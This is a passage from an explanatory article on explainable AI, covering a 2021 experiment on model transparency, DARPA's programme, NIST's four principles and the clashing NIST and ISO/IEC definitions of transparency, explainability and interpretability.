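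Experiments have also cast doubt on whether readable models protect people from errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This shows that transparency can help people predict a model's output without helping them correct it, though it does not undermine Rudin's point about a defendant who has a reason to check each rule.

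Readable models were one of the three official strategies of DARPA's programme, and the University of Texas at Dallas led a team that worked on them. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of 49 researchers who agree with much of Rudin's case, complain that the programme brought post hoc methods into the mainstream and left readable models as an afterthought. Chari and colleagues also found in 2020 that the programme concentrated on explaining single decisions of deep networks after the fact. The complaint by Afroogh and colleagues is more accurate about which methods became popular than about what DARPA asked for.

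### Definitions that disagree

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to settle the vocabulary of explainable AI. It began with a draft, and acknowledged a "complex entanglement of terminology" in a notice reprinted by the Los Alamos Daily Post. The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), states that an explainable system should supply reasons for its results, make those reasons understandable to the people who receive them, ensure that they correctly reflect how it reached the result, and work only within the limits of its design. Understandability and accuracy are separate requirements, so neither a MYCIN trace too long to follow nor a fluent but invented explanation would satisfy both.

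Two years later, NIST's general framework for managing the risks of AI defined three of the field's main terms. The international bodies ISO and IEC had already defined the same terms in a 2020 technical report on testing AI systems, known as TR 29119-11:

| Term | NIST framework (2023) | ISO/IEC testing report (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Answers what happened in the system | How far people can get at the algorithm and data |
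| Explainability | Answers how the system made a decision | How well people understand how it reached a given result |
| Interpretability | Answers why it made the decision, and what the result means to the user | How well people understand the way the underlying technology works |

The two agree fairly well on explainability but differ sharply on interpretability. If the owner of the at-risk plant learns that the label means "likely to die within a month unless you change something", this helps make the system interpretable under NIST's definition but not under the other, because she still does not know how a classifier works. ISO and IEC's main vocabulary for AI, published in 2022 as standard 22989, differs from both on transparency. It requires that the relevant people receive appropriate information about a system, which need not include the algorithm.

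Researchers also use terms inconsistently. *Explaining Explanations in AI* says machine learning has "re-purposed" a word that already had a fairly clear meaning in law, philosophy and the social sciences. Mueller and colleagues warn readers not to confuse explanation with justification, but they use "justification" to mean an account of a system's design that one researcher gives another, the medical knowledge behind a recommendation, or the reason for a single decision.

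Confusion over what "explainable" means affects what researchers measure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has reported on a study which found that researchers often do not test explainable AI on people. Such tests may seem unnecessary if "explainable" describes a type of algorithm, but DARPA intended it to mean that someone understands the result, which only a test on people can establish.

Afroogh and colleagues do not expect to end the disagreement and offer only working definitions for their own paper. They use "explainable AI" only for methods that describe a black box through a second, approximate model or a list of important variables, and "interpretable AI" for models that experts can understand directly. They put "explanation" in quotation marks when they mean what explainable AI methods produce. Under these definitions, MYCIN was interpretable and its WHY command would not count as explainable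 AI, although MYCIN's builders called the command's answers explanations.
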